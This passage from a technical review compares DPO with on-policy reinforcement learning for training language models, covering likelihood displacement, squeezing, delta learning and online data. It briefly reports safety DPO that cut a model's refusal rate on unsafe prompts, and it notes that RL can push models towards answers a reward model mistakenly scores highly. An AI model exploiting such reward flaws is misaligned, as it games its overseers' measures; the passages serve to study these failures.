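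They trace this to how models represent words. A model gives each token a vector and scores the token by how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis, described each word, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, −1) and removes what the two words have in common, which is most of their meaning. A move in that direction changes the score of "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −1.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

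In a more worrying experiment on safety training, Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. They marked refusals as better than compliance and broke ties with a reward model. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training's only purpose was to make it refuse. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models wrote these pairs themselves, so avoiding other models' text is not enough to prevent the problem.

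For longer answers, the theory in the paper suggests measuring similarity with what it calls the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w, H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

Razin and colleagues scored each pair in a standard preference dataset using $H_w$ and $H_l$, the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. They sorted the pairs by this score and trained on subsets of 512. Chosen answers gained probability in low-scoring subsets and lost it in high-scoring ones, with larger losses at higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this effect.

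This result is also evidence that displacement can be avoided. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that it can't, because the chosen answers' expected log-ratio is the negative of a KL divergence and so can't be positive. That would hold if the chosen answers were a typical sample from the reference model, but they are a selected sample, and with some selections they do become likelier.

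### The squeezing effect

Besides similar answers, unlikely ones can also cause trouble. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer can do more damage than lowering the probability of a likely one.

When training lowers the probability of a token, it raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The likeliest token therefore gains the most. The following made-up example takes one large step on a choice between four tokens:

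| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

D had a probability of only one percent, but pushing it down lowered B by six percentage points and raised A by ten. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability among the others. Ren and Sutherland call the first, harmful case the squeezing effect. The upward push on the chosen answer can offset it, but only partly once two long answers have diverged, because the two pushes then act in different contexts.

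They tested for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs written in advance by people or other models. All of the many kinds of answer they tracked became less likely during DPO, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected answers. The probability moved to whatever the model was already most likely to produce. The log-probability of the most likely token at each position, summed over the answer, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. A model in that state tends to repeat itself.

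These experiments ran for eight epochs, compared with one in the Olmo 3 recipe, so they probably exaggerate what happens in a typical DPO stage. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has a good record on general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement there is often benign. The two accounts imply different risks for *Olmo 3*'s pairs. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion one write quite different answers, which should limit displacement caused by similarity. But a competent 7B model presumably assigns low probability to many of the 0.6B model's answers, and such answers cause squeezing.

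### Remedies

Razin and colleagues got the best results by keeping only the 5% of their safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO then raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer, as the Thomson team does, also prevented the drop but raised refusals by less.

Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability. Before DPO, this made the model slightly worse. After four epochs of DPO, its answers beat those of a conventionally trained model in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

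Later work mostly tries to control the downward push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is too easy to tell from the preferred one, because the push on it remains large after there is little left to learn. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* softens the push directly. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead uses an optimiser that avoids regions where the loss curves steeply, because its analysis finds that the downward updates grow fastest there. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the same analysis beyond DPO to GRPO, which also pushes answers down.

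### Delta learning

The downward push also makes it possible to learn from mediocre answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by training on pairs whose chosen answer is no better than what it already writes, as long as the rejected answer is worse in some informative way. SFT on the same chosen answers would do nothing or make the model worse.

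Their simplest test counts the bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1. Swapping the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairing three headings with three left it at 6.1. So the model learned to write more headings from examples that all had fewer than it normally wrote. It also overshot, turning nearly every word into a heading, which is a risk with a loss that has no stopping point.

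To test general quality, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model. The chosen answers were all its own, so it had no better answers to imitate. Its average over eight benchmarks still rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training on reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the drop with reversed pairs makes it believable.

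The gains were larger when training started from Tülu 3's 8B SFT checkpoint, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements, raised the average to 63.0. Pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as good as the checkpoint, with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised it to 63.4 without a judge. Even answers from the 1.5B model, which scored 11.4 points below the checkpoint, produced a gain of 2.1 points when paired with answers from a 0.5B model.

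Geng and colleagues then built pairs from all 21 combinations of seven Qwen sizes. Results improved as the quality gap widened, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. The checkpoint got worse in two cases, where the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. In both cases, training made the chosen and rejected answers less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the model's own, making one of them less likely teaches the model to avoid good behaviour.

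*Olmo 3* reports a similar experience with its non-reasoning model. The team updated its older preference data by using a better judge and having stronger models write the answers, but the results got worse. The team thinks the answers had become too uniformly good to provide much contrast. It fixed this by including answers from weak models for every prompt and always rejecting the worst answer.

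A model trained on preference pairs learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, whether or not that is quality. In delta learning, the preferred answer comes from a larger model than the rejected one. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the Olmo models also learned to be long-winded. For chat, the Olmo team had to discard pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens.

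### Why a weak teacher can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler model, a linear classifier. The true label depends on a direction $\theta^*$, and a classifier is more accurate the closer its own direction is to $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the better and worse teachers' directions make with $\theta^*$. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's moves it, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' directions. The component of that difference along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are bad.

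The teachers' mistakes come along too. With the right amount of training and enough dimensions, the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_\Delta\rangle$$

where $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction that is at right angles to the truth (its errors) and $e_\Delta$ is the same for the difference between the teachers. In a space with many dimensions, two random error directions are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so the right-hand side is close to zero. For instance, with a student that is 80% accurate, teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student.

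The proof assumes the teachers are drawn at random, which is optimistic for language models trained on much of the same internet text. If the student and teachers share mistakes, the right-hand side can be large. The left-hand side also shrinks as the student improves, so the theory predicts smaller gains for models that are already strong.

### The Olmo 3 test

*Olmo 3* reports the most direct comparison of imitation and contrast on a reasoning model. The team further trained a 7B SFT checkpoint in two ways. One run continued SFT on the preference data's chosen answers, which were written by Qwen3 32B. The other used DPO, pairing the same answers with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B.

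| Benchmark | SFT checkpoint | More SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

More SFT lowered the score on all ten benchmarks. DPO raised seven scores and lowered three, and it did worse than the extra SFT on IFEval. DPO's gains were concentrated in maths, code and reasoning, where the two Qwen models differ most.

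The team's explanation is that the chosen answers were weaker than the data the checkpoint had already trained on, so the model had nothing to gain from copying them. That may be right, but Geng and colleagues describe a slightly different situation. In their experiments, SFT on a stronger model's answers helped, and Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, about 13 points above the checkpoint. The extra SFT may have been harmful for another reason, such as a clash in style between the new answers and the earlier ones, or settings that were wrong for a checkpoint that had already seen millions of examples. The team tuned the learning rate and the amount of data for DPO. If they tuned the SFT run less carefully, the 8.4-point difference between the two overstates the advantage of contrast.

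Even if all of that difference is real, it supports contrast in general more than DPO in particular. Geng and colleagues also got delta learning to work with SimPO, a related loss that has no reference model. The DPO run also used 200,000 examples of how a weak model goes wrong, which the SFT run did not. In most current recipes, the alternative to DPO is reinforcement learning, which can also make bad answers less likely. The team's separate runs with and without DPO before reinforcement learning are therefore closer to the decision developers face.

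The team also compared pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. If training only makes a model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, its advantage on single attempts should fade as $k$ grows, because the original model gets more attempts too. The DPO model stayed ahead of the SFT model at every $k$ up to 32, even though its answers were less varied. The team concludes that DPO expanded the range of problems the model can solve.

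Thirty-two attempts per problem are too few to show that DPO adds solutions that were out of the SFT model's reach. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, its pass@32 on that problem is about 28%. Raising its success rate to five in a hundred takes pass@32 to about 81%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Each AIME also has only 30 problems. The team would need to sample the SFT model hundreds or thousands of times per problem and find that it still fails where the DPO model succeeds.

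## Why might on-policy reinforcement learning make DPO redundant?

A separate DPO stage may be redundant because the reinforcement learning after it does the same job on better data. This argument is good if the model sometimes succeeds on the training prompts and the rewards cover whatever the model would have learned from the preference pairs, but it is much weaker if either condition fails.

Spelled out, it has four premises:

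1. DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model have the same best policy.
2. Reinforcement learning already makes bad answers less likely as well as good ones more likely.
3. It works on answers that the model has just written, so it corrects mistakes that the model really makes.
4. Developers can turn the preferences they care about into rewards.

If all four held without qualification, DPO could change where reinforcement learning starts but not where it ends up.

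### The shared optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the reinforcement-learning objective, so the two can have the same solution. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove this for reinforcement learning with a reward model learned from the same preference pairs. They assume that the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, that the policy can represent the best solution, and that training finds the exact optimum. This result alone supports dropping reinforcement learning as much as it supports dropping DPO.

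The theory is more useful for working out what happens when a developer runs both. Suppose DPO reaches its optimum for a preference reward $r_{\text{pref}}$ with strength $\beta_1$. Reinforcement learning then maximises another reward, $r_{\text{RL}}$, with a penalty $\beta_2$ for moving away from the DPO checkpoint. Applying the earlier formula for the best policy twice gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{pref}}(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_{\text{RL}}(x,y)}{\beta_2}\Big)$$

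Even in the ideal case, reinforcement learning makes DPO redundant only if its reward includes the preferences used in DPO. A single run from the SFT checkpoint would reach the same policy as DPO followed by reinforcement learning if its reward combined the reward terms from both stages. If the two rewards are identical and both penalties are 0.1, the two stages are equivalent to one stage with a penalty of 0.05. But if the second reward is only a maths checker, dropping DPO removes the preference term and changes the final policy.

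The formula also applies only with a KL penalty, which the Olmo 3 team and others leave out. When a checker provides the reward and there is no penalty, every policy that always earns a 1 is optimal, whether its explanations are clear or rambling. The starting point will partly determine which of these policies training reaches, so DPO could still affect the result.

### When the equivalence fails

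The proof assumes that the policy can give each answer the probability the formula specifies. A real model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes others too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The example's policy has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each answer has probability 1/3.

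Suppose $\beta=2$ and nearly all the pairs compare the answer worth 2 with the answer worth 1. DPO fits those pairs by raising $\theta$ to about 0.5, which lowers the probability of the best answer from 33% to 19% and the average reward from 2 to 1.88. The labels are clean and the reference model covers all three answers equally, so bad data didn't cause these drops. Reinforcement learning on the true rewards would lower $\theta$ instead.

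Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method wins with unlimited data. "Adequate" in this table means that the model can represent the true reward or the best policy exactly:

| | Reward model adequate | Reward model too weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy adequate** | the two tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy too weak** | reinforcement learning is at least as good | either can win |

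When only the policy is too weak, collecting fresh pairs with online DPO doesn't reliably close the gap. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task in practice, because a reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a policy choosing a token must account for how every possible continuation might turn out.

They also find that DPO can need more data than a reward model. In a toy task with two-token answers, $d$ features and $n$ preference pairs, only $k$ of the features affect the reward of the first token. DPO's error is of order $d/n$, while a reward model's can be as low as $k\log d/n$. With 10,000 features of which 100 matter, the reward model's error can be about eleven times smaller, ignoring constants. However, achieving this rate requires an estimator that is hard to compute. The guaranteed error of the practical alternative shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$,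 so with enough pairs the guarantee is no better than DPO's.

### Coverage of the relevant answers

The DPO loss depends only on answers in its dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show how this can go wrong in *The Importance of Online Data*. In their example, the reference model writes answers A and B but never C, and no pair includes C. Suppose the rewards implied by DPO's log-ratios are 0.01 too low for both A and B. With $\beta=0.1$, that small error makes A and B each about 10% less likely than they should be, and the missing probability has to go to C, which could be any answer. Reinforcement learning would eventually sample C and incur an enormous KL penalty for it.

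To rule this out for DPO, Song and colleagues need what they call global coverage:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C\quad\text{for every possible policy }\pi$$

DPO's policy then falls short of the best policy by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of DPO's implied rewards on the reference model's answers. But some policy always gives the reference model's least likely answer, so $C$ must be at least one divided by that answer's probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-500}$. $C$ is therefore at least $10^{500}$, which makes the guarantee useless.

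Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, meaning the ratio must stay bounded for policies close to the reference. If the learned reward never exceeds $R$ in absolute value, the KL penalty keeps the trained policy within a divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference. The coverage constant for these nearby policies can still be large, but it never exceeds $C$. Song and colleagues also added a KL penalty on fresh samples to ordinary DPO, which improved its summaries, as their theory would suggest.

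This advantage comes from the KL penalty, however, so a recipe that omits the penalty doesn't get the guarantee. Moving probability to answers outside the dataset isn't always bad, either. Song and colleagues show that if the policy generalises in the right way, DPO can make the best answer more likely even when none of the pairs include it and both answers in the pairs become less likely.

Both methods also assume that a single score for each answer can explain people's preferences. Suppose three raters rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can produce that cycle. Swamy and colleagues suggest replacing scores with a model that compares two answers directly. Ordinary DPO and ordinary reward models both fail here, so this isn't a reason to keep the DPO stage.

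### GRPO as a contrast

The premise about contrast holds up best, at least for the form of the update. Take a GRPO group with one right answer, $y^+$, and one wrong answer, $y^-$. The rewards are 1 and 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both ½, and the advantages are

$$A^+=\frac{1-\frac12}{\frac12}=+1,\qquad A^-=\frac{0-\frac12}{\frac12}=-1$$

Ignoring clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length, GRPO moves the weights in the direction

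$$\tfrac12\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

DPO would move them in the same direction for that pair. Only the size of the update differs, because DPO scales it by $\beta$ times a weight that shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly over the rejected one.

If $m$ of $G$ answers are right, the direction becomes

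$$\frac{\sqrt{m(G-m)}}{G}\Big[\,\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}-\overline{\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\,\Big]$$

where the bars denote averages over the right and the wrong answers. The term in brackets equals an average over every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one, so a group with three right and five wrong works like 15 preference pairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) both derive this kind of pairwise form. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* identifies as the size of the update. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one success in eight, and zero if all the answers agree.

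If a model learns mainly from the contrast between better and worse answers, two answers per prompt might be enough. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths problems with three models of up to 7 billion parameters. Training with groups of two answers kept 98.1% of the average performance of training with groups of sixteen, using an eighth of the generated answers and about a fifth of the training time. Some scores fell further than the average. For example, one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved 46.8% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of two, compared with 56.4% with groups of sixteen.

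Lowering the probability of wrong answers may be enough on its own to produce most of the gains from reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones often matched or beat the usual methods.

GRPO, which Wu and colleagues call "secretly" DPO, resembles online DPO. It stops lowering the probability of an error once the model stops making it, while DPO on fixed pairs can keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model would hardly ever write. Lowering the probability of unlikely answers causes Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, so GRPO should suffer less from it. Group-relative updates don't require fresh samples, though, since Yao et al. also give them an off-policy interpretation in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy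 Algorithm*.

### The model's own errors

Offline preference pairs often contain another model's mistakes. For example, Qwen3 0.6B might multiply 12 by 8 and get 86, while the model being trained always gets 96 but sometimes adds 70 instead of subtracting it. Making "86" less likely doesn't correct the sign error. If the model makes that error in three of eight attempts during reinforcement learning, those three answers get negative advantages, so training makes them less likely.

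Small errors can also lead a model into text unlike anything it trained on, a known problem with imitation learning that Jiang and colleagues discuss. For example, if each step of a 100-step solution has a 1% chance of leading the model into unfamiliar text, this will happen in about 63% of its solutions. On-policy training gives the model practice in those situations.

Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains much for ordinary language models, which can't delete a token after writing it and so have little opportunity to recover from a mistake. Reasoning models can at least write that the last step was wrong and try again, so the argument probably applies better to them than to the summarisation models that Swamy and colleagues studied.

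Another objection is that on-policy samples can't add new information about human preferences if a reward model trained on the old preference pairs grades them. In principle, DPO could learn everything the reward model learned from those pairs. The objection doesn't apply to a checker, because each answer it marks right or wrong adds new information.

Reinforcement learning can still help with a learned reward if judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than finding the route. Swamy and colleagues propose that a limited set of preference pairs can be enough to learn the reward model, and that reinforcement learning then uses computation to find the policy. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) likewise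 credits a separate preference model with part of the benefit that others had attributed to on-policy data. On this account, on-policy sampling helps partly because it makes use of a good reward or preference model.

### Preferences as rewards

Most developers who dropped DPO already turn preferences into rewards, and in the two-stage formula above that is the step that makes DPO redundant.

However, if the reward model is too weak to represent what people want, the results of Shi and colleagues favour DPO, which learns from the preference pairs directly. Reinforcement learning also trains the language model towards whatever answers score well, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake.

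Delta-learning pairs might be especially hard to convert into a useful reward model. A reward model trained on Olmo 3's pairs would learn to distinguish Qwen3 32B's answers from Qwen3 0.6B's, partly by their length and style. A long reinforcement-learning run could then optimise those features well past the point where they improve answers. DPO on the same pairs can also reinforce them, but a single epoch leaves less room to over-optimise.

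### When every answer scores the same

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. *NGRPO* (2025) notes that this wastes training samples on very hard and very easy prompts. The best theoretical reason for a DPO stage is that it might raise the success rate on the very hard prompts enough for reinforcement learning to get started.

If each answer succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in a group of eight is $1-(1-p)^8$. At a 1% success rate, that is 7.7%. At 5%, it is 33.7%. These figures and the table below are illustrative and don't come from a measured DPO stage. The table counts groups with at least one success and one failure:

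| Success rate per answer | Groups that give a signal | Answers generated per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 24 |
| 20% | 83.2% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 8.1 |
| 90% | 57.0% | 14 |

If a short DPO stage raised the model's success rate from 1% to 5%, it would cut the compute needed to generate a useful group of answers (one with both successes and failures) by more than three quarters. Since generation takes up most of the compute in a reinforcement-learning run, this could easily save more compute than the DPO stage used. Raising the rate from 20% to 50% would save very little, and raising it from 50% to 90% would leave fewer useful groups, though a developer could then replace the easy prompts with harder ones.

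The calculation overstates the benefit of the warm start because it assumes that every prompt has the same success rate. An average of 5% could also mean that the model always solves one prompt in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case no group gives a signal. To help, DPO therefore has to produce occasional successes on prompts where the model had almost none. Making the model more reliable on easier prompts would raise the average but would not help.

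Developers can deal with rare successes in other ways. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends larger groups for hard problems, because a group of two will usually contain two failures. But Wu and colleagues argue that eight visits to a prompt with two attempts each are at least as likely to produce a success as one visit with sixteen, if the model doesn't get worse in between. Another option is to keep sampling until an attempt succeeds, but *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* cites a finding that this can triple the amount of computation on average. Developers can also start with easier problems or do more SFT.

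The main reason for a warm start with DPO is thus to save compute. A model that starts with a 1% success rate may reach 5% through reinforcement learning alone, so the gain from DPO should shrink as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. DPO could make a lasting difference on problems where the success rate is so close to zero that no run of practical size would ever find a solution. Developers can check whether the gain shrinks by comparing runs with and without DPO.

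### Information from stronger models

A checker that returns 0 or 1 supplies at most one bit of information per answer. It can mark 36 rolls as wrong, but it can't show the model how to solve the problem. Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce a method until the model samples it. A preference pair can include a complete solution by a stronger model, using a method that the model in training might never have sampled.

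*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* uses DPO's loss inside the reinforcement-learning stage. Its method, FEST, treats 128 randomly chosen demonstrations as the preferred answers and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones, while ordinary GRPO runs on a much larger set of problems with known answers. The strength of the DPO term for each attempt depends on whether that attempt was correct and whether any other attempt at the same problem was. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, FEST did better than GRPO alone. Part of the benefit comes from the demonstrations, so the result is stronger evidence for using outside information than for using DPO's loss.

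SFT and on-policy distillation can also bring in outside information. DPO has an advantage over them only if the useful information is in the difference between two answers, as in the delta-learning experiments where imitating the better answer made the model worse. A developer has less need for preference pairs if a good teacher model is available and its writing resembles the student's.

### Behaviour that no reward covers

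Developers can turn many preferences into rewards, but don't always do so. If the reinforcement-learning stage rewards only correct answers, removing DPO may remove the only training on tone, clarity or when to refuse. Preference pairs can also capture habits that nobody thought to put in a rubric, because a rater can prefer one answer to another without being able to say why.

However, a DPO stage before reinforcement learning doesn't reliably protect these behaviours. If the later stage has no KL penalty and doesn't score them, they can drift while the model gets better at maths. A developer worried about this could put preference training last, as Nvidia did with RLHF for Nemotron 3 Nano.

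## Does the loss matter, or where the data comes from?

The source of the answers seems to matter more than the loss. DPO does about as well as GRPO when the model being trained keeps generating new answers for its preference pairs, and both do much better than DPO on pairs fixed in advance. But new answers help only if they are graded reliably, and training on them with a bad enough grader makes the model worse.

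### The 2024 comparisons

Early studies compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older reinforcement-learning method from which GRPO descends. Unlike GRPO, PPO needs an extra network trained to predict how well an answer will turn out. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) worked on improving PPO's implementation and found that DPO performed worse. Ivison, Wang and colleagues compared the same two methods that year in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. But ordinary DPO learns from fixed pairs and PPO from fresh answers, so a gap between them could come from either the loss or the data.

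In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed that ambiguity by using the same loss, IPO, for both kinds of data. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever wider one. The team used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. For the offline runs, they trained directly on the pairs this model had labelled. For the online runs, they trained a smaller preference model on those pairs and used it to label fresh answers. Online training did better on all four datasets when the models had moved equally far from their starting point.

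They then saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them, and trained new models on them. On most datasets this was hardly better than training on the original offline pairs, so training seems to work better when the model gets answers at about the time it would have written them. Shuffling the pairs only a little did no harm. When they replaced the contrastive loss with SFT on the better answer of each pair, online training still beat offline training on two of three datasets, so the loss wasn't the main cause of the gap.

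Tang and colleagues also tried training on offline pairs written by later, better versions of the model. This worked poorly, even when one answer was clearly better than the other, unless at least one of the two answers came from the starting model. Geng and colleagues' delta-learning experiments failed in a similar way when both answers were far above the student's level.

### Varying the loss and the data in one set-up

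*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful of these comparisons because it varies both the loss and the freshness of the data. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also wrote all the answers, so even the offline pairs contain no other model's text.

A separate copy of the model generates the answers, and the team varied $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of that copy. The data is fully online when $s=1$, while offline DPO never refreshes the copy. The team calls anything in between semi-online, and tried $s$ = 5, 10 and 100.

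For maths, a checker compared each final answer with a known one. For DPO, the team used a random correct answer as chosen and a random incorrect one as rejected, and skipped prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong. For chat, the team used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, scored the answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. GRPO used the scores from the same checker and reward model directly.

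The first three columns below give the percentage of maths problems solved. The last two give scores on chat benchmarks, where GPT-4 models compare the answers with another model's.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
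| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO, which keeps the same loss, added 5.0 points on Math500 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Switching from online DPO to GRPO, which changes the loss but uses equally fresh data, added 3.9 points on Arena-Hard but lowered scores by 0.6 on Math500 and 7.9 on AlpacaEval. The two losses performed similarly in maths, and neither was clearly better in chat.

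The semi-online results are more surprising. In maths, refreshing the generating copy every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every one. At a batch size of 64, a developer can generate about 6,400 examples in parallel between refreshes, without waiting for training. In chat, the same interval ($s=100$) was too unstable to use. With only 1,000 prompts and batches of 32, the model would have gone through them all about three times between refreshes. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ one-tenth as large, which lets the model move further from the reference and probably makes old answers outdated sooner.

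Lanchantin and colleagues tried several other losses on the maths problems. Pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, much as GRPO does implicitly, made no substantial difference, and neither did adding GRPO's loss. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer didn't help either. The team's explanation is that the chosen answers weren't losing much probability, so the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found was not much of a problem here.

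In the maths runs, online and semi-online DPO periodically updated the reference model as well as the data, while offline DPO kept its reference fixed, so some of the gain in maths may come from the newer reference. A changing reference can't explain the chat results, where every run kept a fixed reference and the gain was larger. When the team fixed the reference in online maths training, the answers could collapse to a very short length, apparently because the model's shorter answers were more often correct early on.

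The reported standard errors, about 1.3 points on Math500 and 5 on AMC23, come from sampling 50 answers per problem, so they don't include variation between training runs. This omission matters little for the gap between offline and online DPO on chat, but differences of a point or two between the online methods could easily change with another run.

The team also used online DPO to train on chat and maths in different orders:

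| Training data | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training on chat and then maths kept most of the maths gain and gave the best Arena-Hard score, while the opposite order gave very poor maths results. The chat-first order resembles a preference stage followed by RLVR. But the chat stage here was online and used a reward model, unlike the DPO stage in *Olmo 3*, and the two-stage runs also had more training in total.

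### How much of the gain comes from the grader?

Online training usually adds a separate grader as well as fresh answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how much each contributes. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and relabelled a set of human preference pairs with a larger "gold" reward model, which also scored the results. In each of three rounds of iterative DPO, they took a new third of the prompts, the current model generated eight answers to each, and a preference model picked the best and worst for DPO.

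In one version, the preference model was a separate network trained on the original pairs. In another, it was the DPO model's own log-ratios, so training had fresh answers but no separate grader. The team also tested an offline method, DP3O, which keeps the original answers but adds the separate model's probabilities to the labels (for example, a 70% chance that the first answer is better). These are the average win rates:

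| | Original answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Separate preference model, used for probabilities | 68.0 | 74.3 |

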